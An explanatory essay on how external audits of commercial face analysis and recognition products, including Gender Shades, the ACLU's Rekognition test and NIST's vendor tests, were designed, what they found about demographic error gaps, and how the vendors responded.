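# What external audits of commercial face analysis taught about holding AI developers accountable

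## Face analysis products and the kinds of audit

An external audit of an AI system is a test or review by people outside the company that makes it, who answer to someone other than its management. Between 2018 and 2020, outside researchers published audits of commercial products that analyse or recognise faces. The best known, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), reported that software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and it listed the error rates by company name. All three vendors released new versions within months, and by June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had each stopped, paused or ruled out selling facial recognition to the police. The order of these events is easier to establish than how much the audits caused them.

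Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) found in *AI auditing* that AI audits seldom have consequences on this scale. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies and the work of journalists, regulators, consultancies, law firms and civil society groups. Because such consequences are rare, the episode is a natural reference point for anyone designing audits of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

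### Four tasks under one name

Journalists and legislators often use "facial recognition" to mean any software that processes a face. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for non-technical readers, distinguishes several tasks that the phrase covers.

Face detection finds the faces in an image and marks where they are, as when a shop's camera counts customers. Facial analysis infers a trait such as gender, age or expression from a face without identifying the person. A billboard might use it to estimate the age and gender of passers-by. Facial recognition matches a face to an identity, through either verification or identification. Verification compares one face with one other, usually a stored picture of the person someone claims to be. Phones use it to unlock for their owners. Identification compares one face with a gallery of stored faces,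 as when a social media site suggests names for the people in a photo.

Analysis and recognition also work differently. A gender classifier assigns a single photograph to one of its built-in categories. A recognition system, which has no built-in notion of any particular person, uses a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. A finding about one kind of product therefore does not automatically apply to the other. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), objected that two studies of gender classification had been widely cited as evidence against facial recognition, which neither study had tested. Their own vocabulary does little to clarify this distinction, since they use "face analysis" for every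 algorithm that takes in a face, including recognition algorithms.

### Products for sale by the image

By 2017 the large vendors sold these functions through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send inputs to a company's model and receive its outputs. A developer signed up for a key and sent photographs to the model, which stayed on the vendor's computers and returned its answers as text. When Microsoft made its Face API generally available in April 2017, a single request could return a person's age, gender and emotion. Developers built these answers into their companies' applications, so the person the software misjudged was often one of those companies' customers, drivers or job applicants and had no dealings with the vendor.

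The services were cheap, and customers could use them without negotiating. Microsoft charged nothing for the first 30,000 images a month and between $0.65 and $1.50 per thousand after that, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Releases APIs for Face Recognition, Computer Vision, and Content Moderation* (2017). Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, launched a rival product, Rekognition, in November 2016. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Rekognition* (2016) advertised no minimum fees or upfront commitments, and AWS's launch blog post, *Amazon Rekognition*, offered 5,000 free images a month for a year. Slides by Hornsby (2017), an Amazon speaker, gave a starting price of $1.00 per thousand images beyond that and listed law enforcement among the customers, along with travel and influencer marketing. Either company's free monthly allowance would have covered the 1,270 photographs that Buolamwini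 and Gebru used.

Anyone with a developer account could test a face analysis product by uploading photographs with known answers and counting the errors, without an invitation from the vendor. This carried some legal risk, because a vendor's terms of service or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might forbid use of a product beyond its advertised purpose. Buyers could learn little from the vendors' own documents. In the spring of 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru found that none of the three companies they tested reported how its gender classifier performed on existing benchmarks or mentioned its training data, and that Face++'s terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

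A test of this kind uses black-box access, which means the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's internals, training data or company records. It can show that a product fails more often on one group than on another, but it gives only indirect evidence of why. White-box access also lets the auditor see internals such as the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Access to company records is separate, since an auditor might read a firm's testing reports without seeing the weights. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, note that outside auditors typically get only model outputs, because companies often protect the rest as trade secrets.

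### Errors and thresholds

For a facial analysis product the basic measure is the error rate, the share of faces that the software labels wrongly. If it labels 20 of 100 women as men, its error rate on women is 20%. (Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate by way of "positive predictive value", a statistic that normally means something else, but their published figures fit this plain reading.)

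Face recognition software can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it identifies two different people as the same person. In a missed match, or false negative, it fails to connect two pictures of one person. The balance between these errors depends on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a possible match.

Suppose a verification system compares five pairs of photographs and scores their similarity from 0 to 100. Three pairs show the same person and score 95, 85 and 72. Two pairs show different people and score 78 and 40.

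| Threshold | Pairs declared a match | False matches | Missed matches | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 95, 85, 78, 72 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| 80 | 95, 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| 90 | 95 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 5 |

No threshold classifies all five pairs correctly, because one pair of strangers scored higher (78) than two pictures of the same person (72). Buolamwini and colleagues work through five pairs of their own and get the same result. The error rate also depends on which pairs are in the denominator. At a threshold of 70, the system is wrong on one pair in five, but its false match rate is one in two, because only two of the pairs show different people.

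A false match is more likely in identification than in verification, because verification makes one comparison while a search through a gallery of N people can make N. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability f of ending in a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − f)^N. Buolamwini and colleagues give a false match rate of about 1 in 10,000 for systems of the time on a diverse benchmark. At that rate, a search through 10,000 strangers produces at least one false match about 63% of the time. The same systems had false match rates about 20 times higher when the people they compared came from one age group and one region. An operator can raise the threshold for a large gallery, but the system will then miss more true matches.

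Most systems use one threshold for everybody, so Grother and colleagues want reports to give both error rates for each demographic group at that threshold. They complain that most reports give only the missed matches. They also describe investigations in which the operator sets the threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, and a human reviewer picks among them. By contrast, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018) recommended a confidence level of at least 99%, plus human review, for uses that involve civil liberties.

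Facial analysis products also use thresholds, though in 2017 customers could not always see them. Of the three gender classifiers tested in *Gender Shades*, only IBM's returned a confidence score with its label. Microsoft's and Face++'s returned only the label, based on a cut-off the vendor had already chosen.

### Who asks, who pays, who publishes

Audits differ in what the auditor can see, and they differ at least as much in who controls them.

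| Kind | Who chooses the questions | Who pays | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Company staff separate from the builders | The company | The company, if anyone |
| Commissioned audit | The company and the firm it hires, or a law | Usually the company | Whoever the contract or the law names |
| Government testing | The agency | The public | The agency |
| External audit by researchers, journalists or campaigners | The auditors | Their employers and funders | The auditors |

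Internal auditors see the most of a product and see it earliest. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google at the time of writing, recommend internal audits as a check before launch, whereas external audits tend to come after a product has reached its users and perhaps harmed them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) repeats the usual objection that the public does not find a company's review of itself credible. It also calls external auditors' reports objective, which seems generous because outsiders also choose their questions and may have a cause to advance.

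A company can commission an audit from a consultancy or specialist firm. Some laws require this. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires "independent auditors". Birhane and colleagues still class these auditors as internal because they have a contract with the company they examine, which often selects and pays them.

Government testing of face software has mostly meant NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. Developers voluntarily submit compiled software, which NIST runs on its own machines against photographs it chooses, so the test is black-box even though the agency holds the product. The January 2021 *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* rules out anonymous entries, commits NIST to publishing all results under the organisation's name, and lets a developer withdraw only until the software arrives. Grother, Ngan and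 Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, limit developers to one submission every four months, partly to slow them from tuning their software to the test. The 2019 report on demographic differences covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million images, a scale beyond any university group. A limitation of the test is that developers may submit a prototype they do not sell, or nothing at all. NIST has since split the programme into separate tests for recognition and analysis.

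Independent researchers, journalists and campaigners choose their own targets and publish what they like, but their independence limits their access to the systems they audit. Birhane and colleagues add that these auditors lack legal protection and risk retaliation from companies and attacks on their methods.

The literature uses all these labels inconsistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "external" for auditors the company hires and calls the rest "third-party". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls hired firms "second-party" auditors, a term that *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) applies to customers and to other teams in the same organisation. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that work by academics, journalists and non-profits does not conventionally count as auditing. Contracts are also an imperfect guide to independence. The *Gender Shades* paper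 lists Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the three companies tested, yet Raji and colleagues cite the study as an external audit. A better test of independence is whether the company's management could set the audit's questions or withhold its findings.

### From a test to accountability

Raji and colleagues define accountability as the state of being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. An audit can produce accountability only if four things happen in order. First, someone must be able to examine the system. Second, people not involved in the audit must learn the result. Third, someone must answer for the result with more than a press statement. Finally, the product, the terms of its sale or the law must change.

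The kinds of audit tend to fail at different points between examining a product and getting it repaired. An internal audit gives the best view of the product, but its findings may never leave the company. Under NIST's agreement, developers accept testing and publication in advance, but they have no duty to repair anything. Outside researchers can publish at will but cannot compel a reply. Birhane and colleagues divide auditing into four stages: finding out what harm to look for, setting the standard, measuring performance, and communicating the result. Any action after that depends on vendors, their customers, courts and legislators, and an auditor can at most make it awkward for them to do nothing.

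In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru called for more than publicity, writing that accountability includes "actively working to close performance gaps where they arise". They left consent and redress for the people affected outside the study's scope.

### Main events, 2017 to 2020

- **April–May 2017:** Buolamwini and Gebru test gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++.
- **December 2017:** They send the results privately to the three companies.
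- **February 2018:** *Gender Shades* appears with the companies' names.
- **July 2018:** The American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights organisation, publishes a test of Amazon's facial recognition.
- **August 2018:** Researchers retest the three original products and add those of Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos.
- **January 2019:** Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, publish the retest.
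- **May–July 2019:** San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland bar their city agencies from using facial recognition.
- **December 2019:** NIST reports demographic differences in most of the 189 recognition algorithms it tested.
- **February 2020:** Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, warn lawmakers against treating such audits as proof that a product is safe.
- **June 2020:** IBM leaves the facial recognition market, Amazon pauses police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft rules out police sales until a federal law exists.

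## How the outside tests were designed and what they found

A product can fail badly on one group and still have a low overall error rate if few of the test photographs show that group. In 2017 the standard collections of faces included few darker-skinned women, so anyone who wanted to know how commercial products performed on them had to assemble the photographs first.

### Who was missing from the older benchmarks

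Developers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. The usual benchmark for face recognition was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an estimate that 77.5% of its faces were male and 83.5% were white. The developers of a 2014 recognition system reported 97.35% accuracy on it without breaking the result down by race or gender.

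Buolamwini and Gebru examined two newer benchmarks by labelling one photograph of each person for skin type. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015, contained 500 public figures, and its creators had aimed for geographic diversity. Adience, a gender classification benchmark from 2014, had 2,194 people whose photographs were clear enough to label. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. IJB-A included 22 darker-skinned women, or 4.4% of the total.

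The effect on a published score is simple arithmetic, because the overall error rate is a weighted average:

overall error = sum over groups of (group's share of the benchmark × error rate on that group)

IBM's gender classifier had error rates of 34.7% on darker-skinned women, 12.0% on darker-skinned men, 7.1% on lighter-skinned women and 0.3% on lighter-skinned men. Applying those four rates to the mix of people in each benchmark gives very different overall error rates.

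| Benchmark | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | IBM's overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark by Buolamwini and Gebru | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 12.1% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% | 6.6% |
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% | 5.1% |

The last two totals are hypothetical because they assume that IBM's error rates would carry over to other photographs. Even so, a vendor testing on IJB-A's mix of people could have reported less than half the error without changing the product.

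Collection methods made the skew worse. The makers of MegaFace, then the largest public set of faces, used face detection software to pick a million images from a photo-sharing site. Faces the detector missed never entered the benchmark, so it could not test later systems on them.

### Building a benchmark from parliaments

Buolamwini and Gebru took their photographs from the websites of six national parliaments. Members of parliament are public figures with known identities, and governments post their portraits under fairly permissive licences. They also chose parliaments with many women to help balance the sexes. Rwanda had the world's highest share of women in parliament, and Senegal and South Africa came next in Africa. Iceland, Finland and Sweden supplied lighter-skinned faces. Buolamwini (2017), the master's thesis that preceded the paper, describes writing a separate program to download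 the portraits from each site.

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark included 1,270 people: 437 from South Africa, 349 from Sweden, 197 from Finland, 149 from Senegal, 75 from Rwanda and 63 from Iceland.

Each face then needed two labels. The first was skin type, which Buolamwini and Gebru chose over race because skin colour varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. Skin colour also affects the photograph, since default camera settings expose lighter skin better. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators, including both authors, labelled the faces, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive skin types.

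The scale is crude for this purpose. Three of its six types cover people usually seen as white, which leaves three for everyone else. A photograph is also a poor substitute for the questionnaire and light meter that a clinic would use. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", so that an error of one step would seldom move a person between groups. Even so, some people changed groups between the thesis, which counts 281 darker-skinned women among the 1,270 people, and the published paper, which counts 271.

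The second label was gender, which the annotators judged from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They used only "male" and "female" because the products returned only those two answers. None of the vendors documented whether the answer referred to gender identity or biological sex.

The portraits were easy to analyze because the sitters cooperated, faced the camera under steady light, and looked neutral or smiled. Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately chose them as an optimistic case and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

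### Testing as an ordinary customer

Gender Shades tested Microsoft and IBM because of their market share and public demonstrations. It left out Google, which offered no public gender classifier at the time. It included the Chinese service Face++ to check an earlier finding that recognition systems built in Asia and in the West each do better on their own populations, but its benchmark of African and European politicians had no East Asian group, so it could not test this properly.

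The auditors sent the portraits through each company's API and compared the answers with the labels. Raji and Buolamwini later called this a "carrier puppet" audit. In the better-known "sock puppet" audit, researchers pose as end users of a website. Here the auditors posed as a developer using the vendor's model, whose application would pass the model's mistakes on to other people. This method tests the model separately from the quirks of any one application.

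For a subgroup S, such as darker-skinned women, the error rate is

err(S) = (faces in S that the product labelled wrongly) ÷ (faces in S that the product labelled at all)

The auditors accepted every label the products returned, even those with low confidence. The table gives error rates in per cent and the error gap (the worst-served subgroup's error rate minus the best-served subgroup's) in percentage points.

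| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 33.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 34.4 |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the benchmark and at least 61% of each product's errors.

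The four-way split by skin type and gender matters most for Face++. Its classifier did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, but it did worse on women, and its error rate for darker-skinned women was nearly six times as high as for lighter-skinned women. A comparison by skin type alone would have shown error rates of 16.5% on darker faces and 4.7% on lighter ones, wrongly suggesting that Face++ also did worse on darker-skinned men. IBM's classifier did have trouble with darker-skinned men.

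IBM's product returned confidence scores close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A customer who discarded the less confident answers would therefore have seen fewer errors, as IBM later argued in its defence.

### Bad photographs or a bad classifier?

Skin type and country were strongly correlated in this benchmark. Of its 681 lighter-skinned people, 590 sat in European parliaments, and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. The classifiers might therefore have been failing because of worse pictures rather than darker skin.

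Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which had comparable resolution, the most consistent pose and lighting of the six sets, and the widest range of skin types. The pattern held for all three classifiers. Microsoft's was wrong on 23.8% of darker-skinned South African women and made no mistakes on the other groups. Face++ was wrong on 36.0% of the same women and at most 0.5% of any other group. IBM's was wrong on 33.1% of them and at most 5.7% of any other group.

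This is good evidence that image quality was not the main cause, though the comparison groups are small. Only 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% would get all 27 right about one time in 17, so the zeros in that column do not show that the classifiers make no errors on this group.

Skin colour itself may not be the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the vendors' training data. They could not confirm or rule this out because they had only black-box access to the systems.

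### Sample size and missing faces

With a few hundred people in each group, chance has some effect on every figure. Suppose a classifier mislabels 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women, which matches the rate for Amazon's product when researchers retested the market in August 2018. The error rate p is 85/271, or 31.4%. Its standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary between samples of this size, is

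√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.314 × 0.686/271) ≈ 0.028

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 5.5 percentage points, either way, so the true rate plausibly lies between roughly 26% and 37%. Halving that range would require four times as many women in the sample.

By the same calculation, IBM's 34.7% and Face++'s 34.5% are a tie. Microsoft's 20.8% is clearly better than either, since its interval runs from about 16% to 26% and IBM's from about 29% to 40%. For all three, the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men is far too large to be due to chance. But the intervals account only for sampling error. They assume that the 271 are a random sample of the people the product will be used on, and politicians in official portraits are not.

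Raji and Buolamwini's error formula also leaves some failures out of its denominator. A gender classifier must find a face before it can return a label, and the formula excludes photographs in which it finds none. Suppose the product finds no face in 20 of the 271 photographs and mislabels 65 of the remaining 251. The published error rate would be 65/251, or 25.9%, but the product would have failed to label 85 of the 271 women correctly, or 31.4%, as many as before. If detection fails more often on darker faces, excluding those failures also makes the error gap look smaller. A vendor could improve its score by making its detector skip difficult photographs.

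The original study may have excluded a few undetected faces from its error rates. Microsoft's 20.8% does not correspond to a whole number of errors among 271 women, since 56 errors would give 20.7% and 57 would give 21.0%. Neither does Face++'s 34.5%. Both figures would fit a slightly smaller denominator. Audits can address this problem by publishing the number of undetected faces in each subgroup next to the error rate.

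### The ACLU's search of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition on a different task, one-to-many identification. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the test, which cost $12.33. The ACLU loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into Rekognition, then searched them using a public photograph of every sitting member of the House and Senate. The software matched 28 members to someone else's arrest photograph.

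Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress (three senators and 25 representatives), and Snow lists them by name. Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* reports that 535 people were searched, so the false match rate was just over 5%.

Snow describes the threshold only as Amazon's default match settings. The default at the time was 80%, well below the 99% that AWS recommended for uses touching on civil liberties, and Amazon's reply to the test focused on that difference. One reason to test the default is that an inexperienced customer is likely to keep it. But the 5% figure applies only to that setting. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false matches, though the test cannot show how many fewer.

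An algorithm can fail in 5% of searches even if it rarely errs on a single comparison. Rekognition compared each member's photograph with 25,000 others. If the comparisons are independent, 1 − (1 − f)^25,000 = 0.052, which gives a false match rate f of about 1 in 465,000 per comparison. That rate would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but searches of a gallery this large would still link one person in nineteen to a stranger's arrest record.

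The racial breakdown drew the most attention. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, or about 11 of 28, where an even spread would give five or six. Six of the 28 belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus. If false matches fell on members at random, 11 or more would be people of colour a little over one time in a hundred. The disparity is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

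Its source is uncertain too, because false matches depend on the gallery as well as the algorithm. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a slide presentation by the NIST scientist who leads its face tests, works through an example with two groups. The gallery holds 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B, and false matches occur only within a group. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for A and 1 in 10 million for B. A search for a person from A returns a false match about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% for B. Searches for people from A would return false matches even more often if A made up more of the gallery.

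Snow gives no racial breakdown of the 25,000 arrest photographs. If people of colour were more common among them than in Congress, an algorithm with identical false match rates for everyone would still have matched members of colour more often. The makeup of the gallery would then explain part of the disparity. The disparity would still be harmful, because a police gallery built from arrest photographs would have the same effect.

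The test also contained no true matches, so it can't be used to estimate how often Rekognition misses the right person. It didn't compare Amazon with any competitor either.

### NIST's study of 189 algorithms

Neither test could show whether unequal error rates were common across the face recognition industry. NIST designed its December 2019 study to find out, using photographs that no outside group could have obtained. Grother and colleagues drew on four collections from US government operations, covering 8.49 million people in total: arrest photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings.

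The records gave each person's age and sex, but only those for the arrest photographs gave race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

Measuring false match rates requires a large dataset because false matches are rare. The 271 darker-skinned women in the parliamentary benchmark form 36,585 possible pairs. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, those pairs would produce less than one error on average, far too few to compare with any other group.

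The researchers also kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone. Most academic studies had instead held the false match rate constant and compared missed matches. Grother and colleagues point out that this method hides any differences in false matches and misstates the missed matches.

In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the high-quality application portraits, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as common among women as among men, and more common among children and the elderly than among the middle-aged. On American arrest photographs, false match rates were highest for American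 Indians and were also raised for African Americans and Asians.

Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches of any group on arrest photographs, but on border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to picture quality, since police photograph suspects under standardised conditions, while border photographs are taken in haste. The same algorithms confused Black strangers with one another more often than white strangers, so anyone who looked only at missed matches on arrest photographs could have wrongly concluded that the algorithms favoured Black people.

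The researchers tested one-to-many searches using only an FBI collection of 1.6 million arrest photographs. In announcing the study, NIST stressed the higher rate of false matches for African American women, because a false match in a criminal search can lead to a false accusation.

Search algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks showed no detectable difference in false match rates between groups, and NEC's was the most accurate NIST had tested on many measures. A search algorithm can use the gallery to correct for differences between groups, which a one-to-one comparison cannot do. The false match rates of these algorithms also stayed about the same as the gallery grew, although under the formula for independent comparisons they would rise.

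*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, took this as a reason to doubt claims that the technology is inherently biased. The results do show that searches can avoid large differences between groups, but they do not support the broader claim that the best technology treats groups alike, because the exception applied to certain search algorithms on one set of good photographs. NIST found no such general exception in one-to-one matching. The closest case was a number of Chinese algorithms that had low false match rates on East Asian faces.

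Grother and colleagues refused to average the results across algorithms, comparing such a figure to the mean of the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A buyer uses one algorithm and needs to know how that one performs. The study had no results for some products. Amazon, for example, did not submit Rekognition, so the most extensive study of the industry did not cover the product that the ACLU had tested 17 months earlier.

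### What each design can prove

| | Gender Shades | ACLU test | NIST, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Gender classification | One-to-many search | One-to-one and one-to-many recognition |
| Software | Three products on sale | One product on sale, default setting | 189 submitted algorithms, some of them prototypes |
| Vendor's consent | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Photographs | 1,270 | 535 searched against 25,000 | 18.27 million |
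| Errors counted | Wrong labels | False matches | False matches and missed matches |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Yes, with the same portraits | Yes, with similar photographs | No, the photographs are confidential |

*Gender Shades* proves that three companies were selling products with large error gaps on easy photographs. It also supports a ranking of the vendors, within the limits of its sample. It cannot prove anything about face recognition. Its results apply only to April and May 2017, since a vendor can replace the model behind an API at any time.

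The ACLU's test is best used as evidence that face recognition can mistake citizens for suspects. One search session was enough to refute the idea that an off-the-shelf product, used as supplied, would rarely do so. The test is a weak measure of racial disparity because it produced only 28 false matches and the composition of its gallery is unknown.

NIST has by far the best evidence on how large the differences are and how widely they occur. It also keeps its test photographs confidential, which makes it harder for developers to tune their software to the test. But the tests differ from actual use. Grother and colleagues tested no internet or surveillance images, did not examine how people interact with cameras, and left out the human reviewers who choose among candidates in a police investigation. A police force could learn from the study that its algorithm had a high false match rate for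 some group, but not how many wrong arrests would follow.

None of the three establishes why the errors occur. The best clue is that some Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of people in the training data matters. NIST's researchers called this a possible connection and a subject for research, because they had tested the algorithms as submitted, without retraining any.

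### NIST's results in 2025 and 2026

NIST has continued the measurements under a new name, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). The 2019 study had noted that although NIST had been giving developers figures by demographic group since 2017, their main incentive in its tests was to reduce missed matches overall. Grother and colleagues said they would start reporting accuracy in a way that pushed developers to equalise false matches across groups.

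NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with a results table updated on 5 March 2025, now compares the false match rates of one-to-one algorithms across demographic groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, about 1 in 33,000. It then computes the rate separately for 50 groups, formed by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. The table gives the best and worst of the 50 rates and the ratio between them, so customers can compare how evenly products perform across groups as well as how accurate they are.

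The page also explains why better cameras will not remove the problem. Poor lighting or a badly angled camera causes missed matches, but false matches happen even with excellent pictures, when an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another. NIST suggests that too few examples of a group in the training data can cause this.

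Overall accuracy has improved greatly. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) cites NIST's finding that search accuracy improved by a factor of 20 between 2014 and 2018 alone. According to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), on images typical of government use, current systems can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while falsely matching fewer than one pair of strangers in a million. The paper also reports that demographics still affect performance.

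In slides from June 2026, Grother reports that false match rates still depend on demographics for most of the algorithms submitted to the one-to-one test. For example, an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is more than 200 times the first, at the same threshold. These rates come from comparing different people of the same sex, age band and country. Such comparisons are the hardest for an algorithm, but they are also realistic, since an impostor would probably choose the passport of someone similar.

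Searches have the same problem. In one of Grother's examples, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women returned a false match, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

Reporting has become more standardised since 2019. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, under which testers should report false matches and missed matches for each group, along with the differences and ratios between groups. The standard does not prescribe a single fairness score, and reporting a ratio does not oblige a developer to reduce it. Grother advises organisations that run these systems to measure false matches in their own operations, raise the threshold where necessary, and avoid algorithms whose rates vary widely between groups.

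## How vendors were told and what they changed

Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in April and May 2017 and published the results the following February. Before publishing, on 19 December 2017, they sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ a version of the paper without the company names and told them when the study would become public. (Buolamwini and Gebru give the date as 22 December on the project's web page.) On 9 February 2018 the *New York Times* reported the findings under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy" and linked to the published paper, which named all three companies.

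### Seven weeks' notice

The procedure closely follows coordinated disclosure, which computer security researchers use to report newly found flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, which confirms it and judges how urgent it is. The vendor then has a fixed period to prepare a repair before the researcher publishes, whatever the vendor has done. Fixing the date removes the incentive for vendors to delay publication by staying silent. Raji and Buolamwini, who published the retest in 2019 and an expanded account of it in 2023, propose that other auditors of AI products use the same procedure. They treat an error gap as a software defect that threatens people's dignity or access to opportunity.

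Security researchers delay publishing a flaw because attackers could exploit it before it is repaired. That reason did not apply here, since nobody was waiting to exploit IBM's errors on darker-skinned women. The seven weeks of silence protected the vendors more than the public, and the products kept mislabelling people in the meantime. But the delay let the auditors publish the vendors' answers alongside the results, and no vendor could complain that it had not been warned.

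The auditors also had not given the benchmark photographs to any company by the time of the retest in August 2018, so a vendor that wanted to check the findings had to rebuild the test from the parliaments' websites. Security researchers, by contrast, normally give a vendor whatever it needs to reproduce a flaw.

The three companies reacted differently. IBM's Ruchir Puri told O'Brien in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (2019) that he answered "pretty much right away". IBM sent a written response with test results for a new version of its product, and Buolamwini presented those results when she released the study. Microsoft sent a short statement that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing in research on bias. Face++ had not replied by 6 February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini later described it as apparently the least engaged of the three, but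 they had searched only English-language blog posts and American media, so they would have missed anything the company said in Chinese.

### The August 2018 retest

On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again. They added two vendors: Amazon, whose police customers had recently come to public attention, and Kairos, a small private company that had publicly discussed the original findings. In the table, error rates are in per cent, error gaps are in percentage points, and days are counted from the private notice of 19 December 2017.

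| Product | Days to new version | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, Aug 2018 | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, Aug 2018 | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, Aug 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 190 | 34.5 | 4.1 | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 66 | 34.7 | 17.0 | 34.4 | 16.7 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | – | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 6.6 |
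| Amazon | – | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 8.7 |

(Some of the May 2017 figures differ from the original paper's by 0.1 point.)

All three named vendors had improved, and the changes were too large to be due to chance. Raji and Buolamwini note that no vendor's overall performance got worse as its gap narrowed. The retest also adds to the evidence that poor photographs were not the main cause of the errors, since Microsoft's new classifier mislabelled almost nobody in the same pictures.

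IBM released its new version first and improved least. Its improvement was also uneven, which the size of the gap doesn't show. The percentages imply that IBM's old classifier mislabelled about 154 of the 1,270 politicians, 94 of them darker-skinned women. The new one mislabelled about 56, including 46 darker-skinned women. Errors on darker-skinned women had only halved, while errors on everyone else had fallen from about 60 to about 10. As a result, the share of IBM's mistakes that involved darker-skinned women rose from 61% to about 82%.

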